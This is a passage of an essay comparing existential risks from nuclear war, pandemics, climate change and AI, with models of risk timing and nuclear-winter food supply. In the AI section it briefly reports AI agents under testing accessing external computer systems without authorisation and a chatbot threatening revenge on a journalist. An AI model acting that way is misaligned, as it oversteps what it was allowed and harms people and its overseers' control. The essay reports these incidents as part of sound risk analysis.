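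The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Some 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and more than 2,100 were on high alert. The total has fallen in most years since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than new ones have entered service. SIPRI expects this trend to reverse. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) shows that the number of usable warheads has already risen by roughly 130 in a year. The total can fall while the number of usable warheads rises if the dismantled warheads had already been retired.

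An increase of 130 is little more than 1% and would hardly change the effects of a war. Ord is more concerned about what could happen if arsenals keep growing. He kept his original estimate low partly because scientists knew of no way a war with today's weapons would kill everyone, and that lack of a known way would be less reassuring if arsenals were much larger. For now, there is better evidence that the chance of a nuclear war has risen than that such a war has become more likely to end humanity.

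### Pandemics

COVID-19 changed what people knew about pandemics and what they could do about them, though it was not an existential risk. The best news was how quickly vaccines were developed. They had usually taken decades, and experts expected one for COVID-19 to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within a year. A faster vaccine shortens the time that people have to survive by other means, such as keeping apart.

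Ord is also hopeful about cleaner air. Passengers on planes caught the virus surprisingly rarely, even when they sat near someone infected, largely because modern planes filter their air well. Offices and schools could install similar systems, or use a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without damaging skin or eyes. The equipment would reduce the danger only if installed, but it could then work against a pathogen that nobody had identified yet, without relying on people to change their behaviour.

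Some scientists make pathogens deadlier or more infectious to study them. This research continues much as before, even though pathogens have escaped from laboratories more often than most people realise and, according to Ord, credible investigations are about evenly split on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

AI could add to the danger by helping more people make pathogens. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but the more people who have the skills, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 10,000 people had the skills, there would be about a 0.1% chance that the group included such a person. If AI increased the group to a million, the chance would be nearly 10%.

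AI models may not give beginners these skills. The models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but a person can know what to do and still ruin an experiment. The few earlier studies of practical laboratory work were short or involved no more than about ten people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI on tasks that could serve good or harmful ends. They registered their plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which reduced the risk of bias. Of the people with AI help, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

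In two groups of a hundred, that would be about five successes against seven, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence against a small benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Newer models may also help more. A trained biologist might get more out of any model than a beginner would, and the people most likely to cause a pandemic may not be beginners.

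The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria raised estimates of biological risk only because biologists now understand how dangerous the bacteria might be; nobody has made them. By contrast, the decline in American public health agencies that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes is a real loss of protection.

### AI

The AI systems that worried Ord most in 2020 resembled AlphaGo and its successors, which developers trained to win whatever their opponent did. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, and Ord saw some advantages in the change. A language model is not inherently an agent that pursues goals. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so developers no longer need to work out how to give it that information, though they still have to make it act accordingly. He also thought progress might level off near human ability, because the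 models learned from text that people had written.

These advantages look smaller now. Companies have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, as Ord expected. Developers also train the models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, so human writing is no longer their only source of skill. In 2026, agents that leading AI laboratories were testing or training accessed external computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are more relevant to loss of control than a chatbot's offensive remarks, although breaking into a computer system is still very far from taking over the world.

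Competition between companies has made the danger worse. In early 2023 Microsoft rushed out a chatbot to challenge Google's search engine, and the chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had criticised it. Ord thought it was only imitating a character who would want revenge. He was more worried that large technology companies, which understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did, would push for risky releases and resist regulation.

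Governments started to take the risk more seriously in the same year. Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers warned publicly about extinction, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain. The United States and Britain set up institutes to study AI safety, and President Biden signed an order on the safety of the most advanced systems. Ord counted better governance as the main improvement in AI risk. The Trump administration has since revoked an earlier order on AI safety, so part of that improvement didn't last.

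### Ord's review and RAND's forecast

Willis and colleagues, writing in the same year as Ord's talk, expect the risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and severe pandemics to grow over the coming decade. They expect the risks from the other two hazards they studied, asteroids and supervolcanoes, to stay the same or fall. Human activity is driving the increases. They are too uncertain about AI to say with any confidence how much its risk will grow.

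This doesn't necessarily contradict Ord, who thought the climate risk had gone down. He compared what people knew in 2024 with what they had known in about 2019, and he counted only existential risk. Willis and colleagues looked ahead and included other global catastrophes. Floods and famines could get worse in the 2030s even if extreme warming by 2100 has become less likely.

The two agree that nuclear risk is rising. After their work came out, India and Pakistan fought and New START expired, which supports their view.

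For pandemics, Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural outbreaks will become more common, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. Engineered pathogens account for much of the existential risk, so the evidence is stronger for the less important part of the danger. Better medicine could also make each outbreak less deadly even as outbreaks become more frequent.

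### What the Forum's experts worry about

Every year the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, asks experts around the world to rate the severity of 33 global risks. More than 1,300 responded for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The table compares their rankings with the two assessments of danger, matching each hazard to the closest item on the Forum's list.

| Hazard | Ord: change from about 2019 to 2024 | Willis and colleagues: coming decade | Forum's item | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
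|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Down | Rising | Critical change to Earth systems | 24th | 3rd |
| Nuclear war | Up | Rising | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Pandemics | Mixed | Rising | Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |
| AI | Mixed | Rising, amount uncertain | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |

Economic conflict between countries comes first on the two-year list, followed by false information. Extreme weather comes first on the ten-year list.

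The experts were rating general severity over two years, not the chance of extinction, so someone who expected high inflation and thought a nuclear attack very unlikely could reasonably rank inflation above nuclear weapons. The rankings are useful here mainly because they show how concern has changed.

AI rises further than any other risk between the two lists. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see the danger as distant, or count it under another risk on the list, such as false information or war. The second explanation is the same classification problem that makes AI-designed pathogens hard to count. If respondents counted military AI under armed conflict, AI's 30th place understates how much it worries them.

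Respondents may also have been thinking about dangers other than extinction. The Forum's discussion of AI covers jobs and society as well as security, so AI's fifth place over ten years doesn't show that they fear extinction.

### Public opinion and the Doomsday Clock

The public ranks the risks differently. In the polls that 80,000 Hours mentions, young people routinely put climate change first. Many of them may be thinking of harm they expect to see in their own lives, which is a reasonable way to judge what is most pressing. The Forum's youngest respondents also worry about the environment, but those under 30 rank biological, chemical and nuclear weapons tenth over the next ten years, while respondents as a whole rank them 20th.

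The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created the Doomsday Clock in 1947 to express its concern about how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the Bulletin's board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board blamed aggressive nationalism and the collapse of international cooperation, and discussed nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI.

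The Clock is a warning from a small group of specialists and doesn't measure how worried anyone else is. It is also a poor guide to which risk deserves most effort, because a rise in nuclear risk and a fall in climate risk could cancel out in a single time. The written statement is more informative because the board gives separate reasons for each hazard, though not the number of seconds each one contributed.

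The board is also more critical of the response to climate change than Ord was. It calls recent government responses "profoundly destructive", whereas he thought past action had already made the worst outcomes less likely. Both could be right, since the board wrote two years later and considered droughts and deadly heat as well as the end of civilisation.

### Funding

Donations and government budgets are a better test of priorities than surveys, because money spent on one risk is no longer available for another.

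The clearest change is in work to prevent nuclear war. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of all funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction. Its money paid for some of the work that helped persuade the US government to agree to New START. The foundation then left the field, and some experts had to find other careers. Ord says this happened when the world needed their help more than at any time in the previous three decades.

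Suppose the field had $100 million before the foundation left and $55 million afterwards, and no other donor replaced the loss. An extra $1 million would have increased the total by 1% before the foundation left, and would increase it by about 1.8% now. On the neglectedness test, nuclear work became a better use of money even before counting the rise in danger. This assumes that the field can still use the money well. If the experienced people have left, a new donor may first have to pay to train replacements.

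Pandemic funding didn't follow the danger either. Biosecurity specialists expected governments to overspend after COVID-19 and then lose interest, so they planned to set money aside for future pandemics while it was plentiful. But governments never overspent. Ord describes spending on defence against future pandemics as disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States.

80,000 Hours' comparison of climate and pandemic funding shows how unequal spending is, but its figures cover only one period, so they can't show whether spending has changed with the danger.

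### Where attention and danger moved together, and where they parted

Concern about AI has grown along with evidence of what AI systems can do. The launch of ChatGPT let the public see the progress for themselves, and warnings from leading researchers gave politicians a reason to act. But in 2023, attention grew faster than knowledge. Ord's 2020 book had already made the arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and language models had been improving for years, yet a useful product and warnings from a few famous people drew much more attention than the arguments had.

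Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of attention falling while danger rose. The chance of war increased and the treaty limits ended, while funding for work on the problem fell by almost half. In the Forum's two-year ranking for 2026, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons were among the risks that fell furthest from the previous year. The survey came out a few weeks before New START expired, but the expiry date was already known. Respondents ranked armed conflict between states fifth, but they seem to have been much less worried about the weapons that could make a war catastrophic.

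The attention COVID-19 drew to pandemics produced surprisingly little lasting protection. The disease filled the news for more than a year and made a global disaster easier to imagine, yet infectious diseases stayed at 27th on the Forum's two-year list from one year to the next. Ord noticed that countries united against the virus for only a few months before old political divisions returned. If that is typical, supporters of pandemic defences need to have plans ready before the next outbreak, because they may have only a few months to get them funded.

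For climate change, short-term concern and existential risk have both declined, but apparently for different reasons. Ord lowered his estimate because of emission paths and climate sensitivity. The Forum's respondents moved critical change to Earth systems down seven places over two years as they became more worried about trade wars and the economy. Those worries don't explain the whole drop, because the severity scores for every environmental risk also fell, and those scores don't depend on what else is on the list. But environmental risks still take the top three places in the ten-year ranking, so respondents can't have concluded that the long-term danger had gone away. Respondents might drop climate change from their short-term worries again even if new research showed the planet to be far more sensitive to carbon than scientists now think.

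## How much the timing of a risk should count

The World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Rankings of existential risks can also depend on how far ahead people look. A nuclear war could start tonight, whereas AI systems able to take over the world may be more than a decade away. Some people would rank nuclear war first for that reason alone. Whether they are right depends on why an earlier date should matter, and the possible reasons differ greatly in strength.

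### The chance of surviving until a later risk

A later danger matters only if humanity survives the earlier ones. Work on deflecting an asteroid due in 2090 would be wasted if a war killed everyone in 2050. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, includes the chance of an earlier catastrophe in a discount rate, because it lowers the expected value of any work whose benefits would come afterwards.

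The discount is usually small. If the war has a 10% chance of happening, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to 2090, so work on the asteroid loses only a tenth of its value. That will rarely change a ranking when estimates of the risks can differ by a factor of a hundred.

For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, even this tenth can cancel out. Suppose the asteroid would also have a 10% chance of killing everyone alive at the time. The chance of surviving both dangers is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and preventing either one raises it to 90%. Work against either danger does nothing for long-term survival if the other kills everyone. Preventing the war still has the advantage that people would get to live through the 40 years in between.

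### Work that cannot wait

A stronger reason to favour near risks is that there is less time to work on them. Only people alive now can do anything about a danger due in 2030, whereas work on one due in 2090 can start next year or in 2050, and many of the people who will eventually do it haven't been born.

The timing of a risk matters because work on it has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows, and assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. If people will do 100 years of research on a near problem and 1,000 on a distant one, an extra year increases the total by 1% for the near problem and 0.1% for the distant one, so it adds ten times as much to the chance of solving the near problem.

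He applied this to the date of human-level AI, comparing safety work for AI that arrived within 20 years of 2015 with work for AI that arrived in the following 50. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied these median estimates:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the early period as in the late one.
- Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, because people can see near problems more clearly.
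- The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying the three factors gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work for the early period was about three times as valuable, even though AI was much less likely to arrive then.

In a second model, work done today also attracts more work later. This favours the distant problem, because there is more time for the work to grow. Using the researchers' estimates, work for a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work for an early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Only five to eight people estimated each number, and their estimates differed enough to reverse the result.

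Forecasts have changed since then. His early period ends in 2035, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038. If the two periods were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, both models would favour preparing for an early arrival, by factors of 15 and 3. The other estimates are out of date too, so these factors show only how much the answer depends on the forecast.

### Soon, sudden and sharp

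In *The Precipice*, Ord advises people to prioritise risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. His reasons for prioritising soon risks include that the chance to address them will pass first and that people will probably have more resources to deal with later ones. A sudden risk does its damage quickly, which leaves governments little time to react. A sharp risk is unlikely to follow smaller disasters, so people may get no warning.

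The same hazard doesn't always rank highest on all three tests. Climate change is slow, and people have already had many warnings. Nuclear war could come soon and suddenly, but people have seen the danger in the bombing of two cities in 1945 and the close calls since then. Whether an AI takeover would be sharp depends on how gradually AI improves.

*The Precipice* has no rule for combining the tests, as *A Critique of The Precipice* points out. Suppose one person puts AI first because it is more probable and sharp, and another puts nuclear war first because it is sooner and could weaken humanity against later threats. Ord's advice can't settle their disagreement. People could also choose weights that favour a conclusion they already hold, or one that suits their industry.

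The criticism is fair, but the tests are still useful as reasons to expect that a risk will get too little work. Estimates of how much work a risk will get before it strikes, and how much an extra dollar would add, already account for most of this, so giving the risk extra priority for being soon would count the same advantage twice.

### State risks and step risks

Present and future dangers can also be hard to compare because they build up differently. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first AI system far more capable than people. Waiting ten more years adds ten years of state risk but doesn't by itself increase a step risk.

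Suppose a state risk has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one for *n* years is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% over 10 years, 3.9% over 40 and 9.5% over 100.

Now suppose that creating advanced AI carries a single 3% risk and that, if all goes well, AI ends the yearly danger, perhaps by helping rival governments verify disarmament. If AI arrives in 10 years, its risk is three times the accumulated danger. If it arrives in 100 years, the accumulated danger is about three times the AI risk. The two are equal if AI arrives in about 30 years. People who agree on the size of both the yearly danger and the AI risk could therefore rank them differently if they expect AI at different times.

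The timing of a risk also affects which measures are worth starting. The table compares a measure that halves the yearly danger straight away with one that does the same after 20 years of preparation.

| AI ends the danger after | Accumulated danger without the measure | Points saved if it works now | Points saved if it works after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 40 years | 3.9% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
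| 100 years | 9.5% | 4.6 | 3.7 |

A protective measure that takes decades to put in place is useless if AI arrives in 10 years, but nearly as good as a faster one if AI takes a century. A modest treaty that governments could sign next year might therefore be better than a much more ambitious one that would take decades to negotiate.

A yearly danger of 0.1% is probably too high for nuclear war as an existential risk. The study of close calls gave that figure as the low end of its range for the collapse of civilisation, not for extinction. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a century, is about a hundred times lower. On his figure, even a century of waiting would add a risk of only 0.1%, so the date AI arrives would barely affect how its risk compares with that of nuclear war.

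AI might also increase the danger, for example by upsetting nuclear deterrence. If AI arrived in 10 years and doubled the yearly danger to 0.2%, the total over a century would be about 17% instead of 9.5%. If it arrived in 40 years, the total would be about 15%. An earlier arrival therefore reduces the total only if AI lowers the yearly danger.

### Whether delaying AI would lower the total risk

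If AI could end other dangers, that is an argument for building it sooner. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares what humanity would gain and lose from a year's delay. Its guess is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by one percentage point. Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, natural hazards and similar state risks add up to only about 0.003 points a year. On these figures, a year's delay would prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added.

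Nobody can check the guess about alignment research, but it could be far too high without reversing the conclusion. Even with a state risk of 0.1% a year, a delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added. The paper's claim that AI could be delayed for 1,000 years without adding much state risk is less convincing, because 0.003 percentage points a year would add up to about 3%.

Other step risks provide a better argument for hurrying. Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and other dangerous technologies this century add up to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. The total risk would be about 17% if humanity faced those technologies first and AI afterwards, but only 10% if AI came first and could then keep the other technologies safe.

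But developing AI sooner leaves less time for alignment research. If each lost year raises the AI risk by one percentage point, bringing AI forward by a little over seven years cancels the benefit of changing the order of the risks.

Governments could avoid this trade-off by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach Bostrom calls differential technological development. This approach would require cooperation that a war or an arms race could easily end. A delay in AI development could also backfire if computers kept getting cheaper, because many more groups might be able to build a dangerous system by the time the delay ended.

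### Why the answer differs for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less willing to wait because he considers only people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%.

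The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer, delaying the launch is often best in Bostrom's models, though rarely by more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In many cases the best time to pause is after developers have built a highly capable system but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom also finds that developers do better if they base the launch date on test results than if they fix it in advance.

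A 2021 model by Binder helps explain why Bostrom's delays are so short. As Bostrom summarises it, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the background danger accumulates. On the guesses in the 2022 paper, a year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%, a proportional gain of 2%. The background danger to humanity is perhaps 0.1% a year or less, so waiting makes humanity safer. But someone with 40 years left faces a background danger of about 2.5% a year from ordinary causes of death, so for that person waiting loses slightly more than it gains.

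A ranking of existential risks should use the figure for humanity, since ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity's survival. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but he cites his earlier paper showing that very long delays could be best for future generations if they made an existential catastrophe less likely.

### When the date is unknown

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median estimate was 2038 for AI systems that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He couldn't rule out their arrival within nine months, and he also wanted people to prepare for an arrival after 2040. In 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* collected forecasts with midpoints between 2040 and 2066, though several were for a less demanding milestone, AI that matches people at most jobs.

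With such a wide spread, using only the middle date can be misleading. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 12 or 40 years, and its arrival would end a danger of 0.1% a year. The accumulated danger would be 0.2%, 1.2% or 3.9%, which averages about 1.8%. Planning only for an arrival in 12 years would underestimate the danger by a third.

The date matters even more for choosing projects. Ord gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless to start if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. He accepts that work for an early arrival is more neglected, and that society would be least prepared for one. But he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He would prefer different people to specialise in different dates,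 so that they don't all rely on the same one.

The right response to other hazards also depends on when the harm would come. According to *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, if climate change did enormous damage within the next decade, the cause would probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming. Cutting emissions addresses gradual warming but might come too late to prevent sudden damage from a feedback.

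### When each kind of work does most good

Someone who has chosen a risk still has to decide what to do about it now and what to leave for later. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from 2014, describes one reason to wait and four to start early:

- **Nearsightedness** favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early research may address the wrong problem.
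- **Course setting** favours starting early. If people are working on the wrong thing, the sooner they find out, the less effort they waste.
- **Self-improvement** also pays off more when it comes early. A researcher who trains at 25 has longer to use the skills than one who trains at 50.
- **Growth** can multiply later work. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work, until most of those who are easily interested have joined.
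- **Serial depth** means that some stages of work have to follow others. Builders can't start on a skyscraper's tenth floor before they finish the ninth, and extra workers can't completely make up for a late start.

Ord thought that research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending more of the following decade on growth, skills and direction, and leaving more of the specialised research until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract other scientists to the subject. He was least sure about serial depth, because he didn't know how many years ahead such research had to begin.

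The essay's AI timelines are out of date. Ord relied on expert surveys with median dates of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which put most of the danger 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside mainly for preparation ended in 2024, and his current median is 2038, only 12 years away. A movement that doubled in size every five years could have doubled five times in 25 years, but it can double only twice in 12. By his own reasoning, direct research on AI safety should now get a larger share of the effort.

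For nuclear war, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait because people already understand the weapons and have decades of experience with arms control. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for money and political influence, which people can use against whichever risk turns out to be most important. A donor who doesn't trust any current ranking could therefore save money for later, but the savings would do nothing in the meantime to reduce a danger that accumulates every year.

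### Thorstad's challenge

People usually consider it extremely important to survive the next few decades because they expect a very long future afterwards. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high level of risk undermines this expectation. He uses a model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century of human life has the value *v* and each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

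*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, the value of four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains only *f* × *v*. Halving the 20% risk, for example, raises the chance of surviving the century from 80% to 90%. Survival secures this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth 4*v*, so an extra 10% chance of survival is worth 10% of 5*v*, or 0.5*v*.

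The gain would be the same if the risk were only 2%. Halving it would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, but this century and the future after it would be worth 50*v*, so the gain would still be 0.5*v*. When the risk is higher, halving it raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is worth less. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so believing that the risk is high gives no extra reason to halve it.

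Halving the risk in every century is worth ten times as much as halving it in this century alone. The value of the future rises from 4*v* to 9*v*, a gain of 5*v*. (The general formula for the gain is *f* / (1 − *f*) × *v* / *r*.) This is a reason to prefer measures with lasting effects, such as durable institutions. But few things done today could still be reducing risk in a thousand years, and 5*v* is only the value of five centuries.

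In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people overestimate the value of reducing risk when they ignore the background risk or confuse the risk in one period with the total over all time. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that chance to only 12%.

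The model weakens the case for putting existential risk ahead of causes such as poverty more than it changes the order of the risks. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point has the same value whether it works by preventing nuclear war or by making AI safer. One such measure would be worth more than another only if it also made later centuries safer.

### The reply that danger will fall

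The usual reply is that today's danger is unusually high and won't last. Ord argues that humanity cannot survive long at this level of risk and must soon become much safer or destroy itself, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If a short dangerous period can be followed by a very long safe one, surviving the dangerous period is worth far more than the constant-risk model implies.

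*High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates how much more. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the cut would be worth 0.1*v*.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
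|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The paper compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

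Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so quickly. If it is high because technology has become more powerful, further advances could raise it more. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed reason for optimism. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the reply, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the largest risks come from new technology. Safety research can also produce dangerous technology. In addition, the model assumes that governments spend the ideal amount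 on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

These objections make a safe future less certain, but even a small chance of one greatly raises the average value of reducing risk now. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7*v* on average, 17 times its value if the constant risk were certain. The value would be lower if humanity faced several dangerous periods instead of one, which Muñoz Morán calls the Great Filters Hypothesis in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*.

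Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. If AI ended it this century and left a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20*v*. That would apply to nuclear risk as much as to AI risk, because a war before AI arrived could also stop humanity from reaching safety. AI safety work would have a further benefit if it made AI more likely to end the dangerous period.

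## Whether reserves, refuges and backup systems work against each risk

If humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, food reserves, refuges and backup systems could help it survive, but only if they work in the disaster that happens. Stored grain doesn't stop a virus, and a sealed bunker doesn't help people who run out of food inside it. Food comes first here because a loss of sunlight would affect people far from the war or eruption that caused it.

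### How long stored food would last

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) estimate that the world has about half a year of food in storage, but they expect smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia to block the sun for five to ten years. Storing enough food to last that long would be very expensive, and the stockpile would not be ready in time for a disaster that came soon. If governments bought the food quickly, they would leave less for everyone else, and millions more people would go hungry.

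Some countries have much more than half a year's supply of food. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and all trade stopped. Its stocks would last 21 to 22 months if this happened in September, just before farmers bring in most of the maize and soya, and almost 70 months if it happened in December.

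Both figures depend on strict rationing. People would eat an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste about 13% of their food instead of a third, and stop feeding edible crops to animals or turning them into fuel. The country's chickens, pigs and cows contain enough food for over five months, but Richards conservatively expects people to preserve only about 30% of it after slaughter. Most other countries store much less food per person.

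### How far harvests could fall

Food stocks last longer if farms still produce something. After a nuclear war, the harvest would depend largely on how much black smoke from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Smoke can stay there for years, whereas rain soon washes it out of the lower air.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) argues that even a limited nuclear war would severely affect food supplies. It cites a study that used several crop models to estimate the effects of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. In the models, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soya fell by about 12% in the first year, much more than in the worst natural variations on record.

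Robock, Xia and others also connected climate simulations to models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The table gives three of the wars they simulated.

| War | Smoke in the stratosphere | Fall in calories from crops | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 7% on average for five years | 0.26 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
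| United States and allies against Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | About 90% in the third and fourth years | 5.3 billion |

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that people eat half of the grain now grown for animals, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can. It uses the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that skin cancer from damage to the ozone layer would cause more than 75,000 extra deaths in some cases, far fewer than famine would cause.

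Whether countries share food matters greatly in all but the largest war. If they shared everything equally, wasted nothing and fed no crops to animals, the simulated harvests would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of smoke. That is a lot to hope for, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 although farmers grew enough for everybody.

Even after the largest war simulated, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. The real number could be lower, because the simulations leave out fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order. But on these figures, a nuclear winter is much more likely to end civilisation than to kill everyone.

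Present stocks hold half a year of food. They could cover a 7% shortfall for five years, which adds up to 35% of one year's food. They would cover a 50% shortfall for a year and a 90% shortfall for less than seven months. This rough calculation assumes that the supply of all food falls by the same proportion as crops and that people share the stocks until nothing is left.

### The dispute over soot

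Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says scientists are divided over the climate effects of nuclear war. Much of the disagreement is about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

The US Congress requested an independent review of the question, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee did no modelling of its own. It followed the chain of events from explosion to famine and found that the uncertainty grows with every step. Modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well their rubble would burn. Separate fires might merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising air can carry smoke very high. Rain could remove some of the smoke as it rises. The committee concluded that the uncertainty is greatest about the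 fires and how people would behave afterwards.

The leading research groups disagree mainly about firestorms, according to an EA Forum post, *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter*. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that firestorms were very unlikely even where there was a lot to burn, so almost no soot would rise high enough to matter. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, didn't estimate how likely firestorms were, but found that if one formed, it could well carry soot to the stratosphere. This agrees with the work of Robock's group at Rutgers University.

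There are two good reasons to doubt the Los Alamos result. The model can't reproduce the firestorm that the Hiroshima bomb started, and it simulated a plume of dry air. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which lifts the smoke further. Later simulations that included moisture suggest that a firestorm could send soot into the stratosphere if the relative humidity were about 50% or more, as it is in most places for most of the year.

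On the other hand, the largest estimates may assume too large a war. The 150 million tonnes of smoke come from 4,400 weapons, while the National Academies' largest scenario has 2,000. The Academies also think a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it. A war with 2,000 weapons and similar targets would probably have effects between those of the two larger wars in the table.

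Current evidence is enough to justify preparing for a nuclear winter, but not to say how likely a given war would be to cause one. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own study in 2027.

### Foods that need little or no sunlight

Denkenberger and colleagues, who research resilient foods, say that the various kinds together could supply everyone's calories several times over once production is running. But people would starve if production took too long to start.

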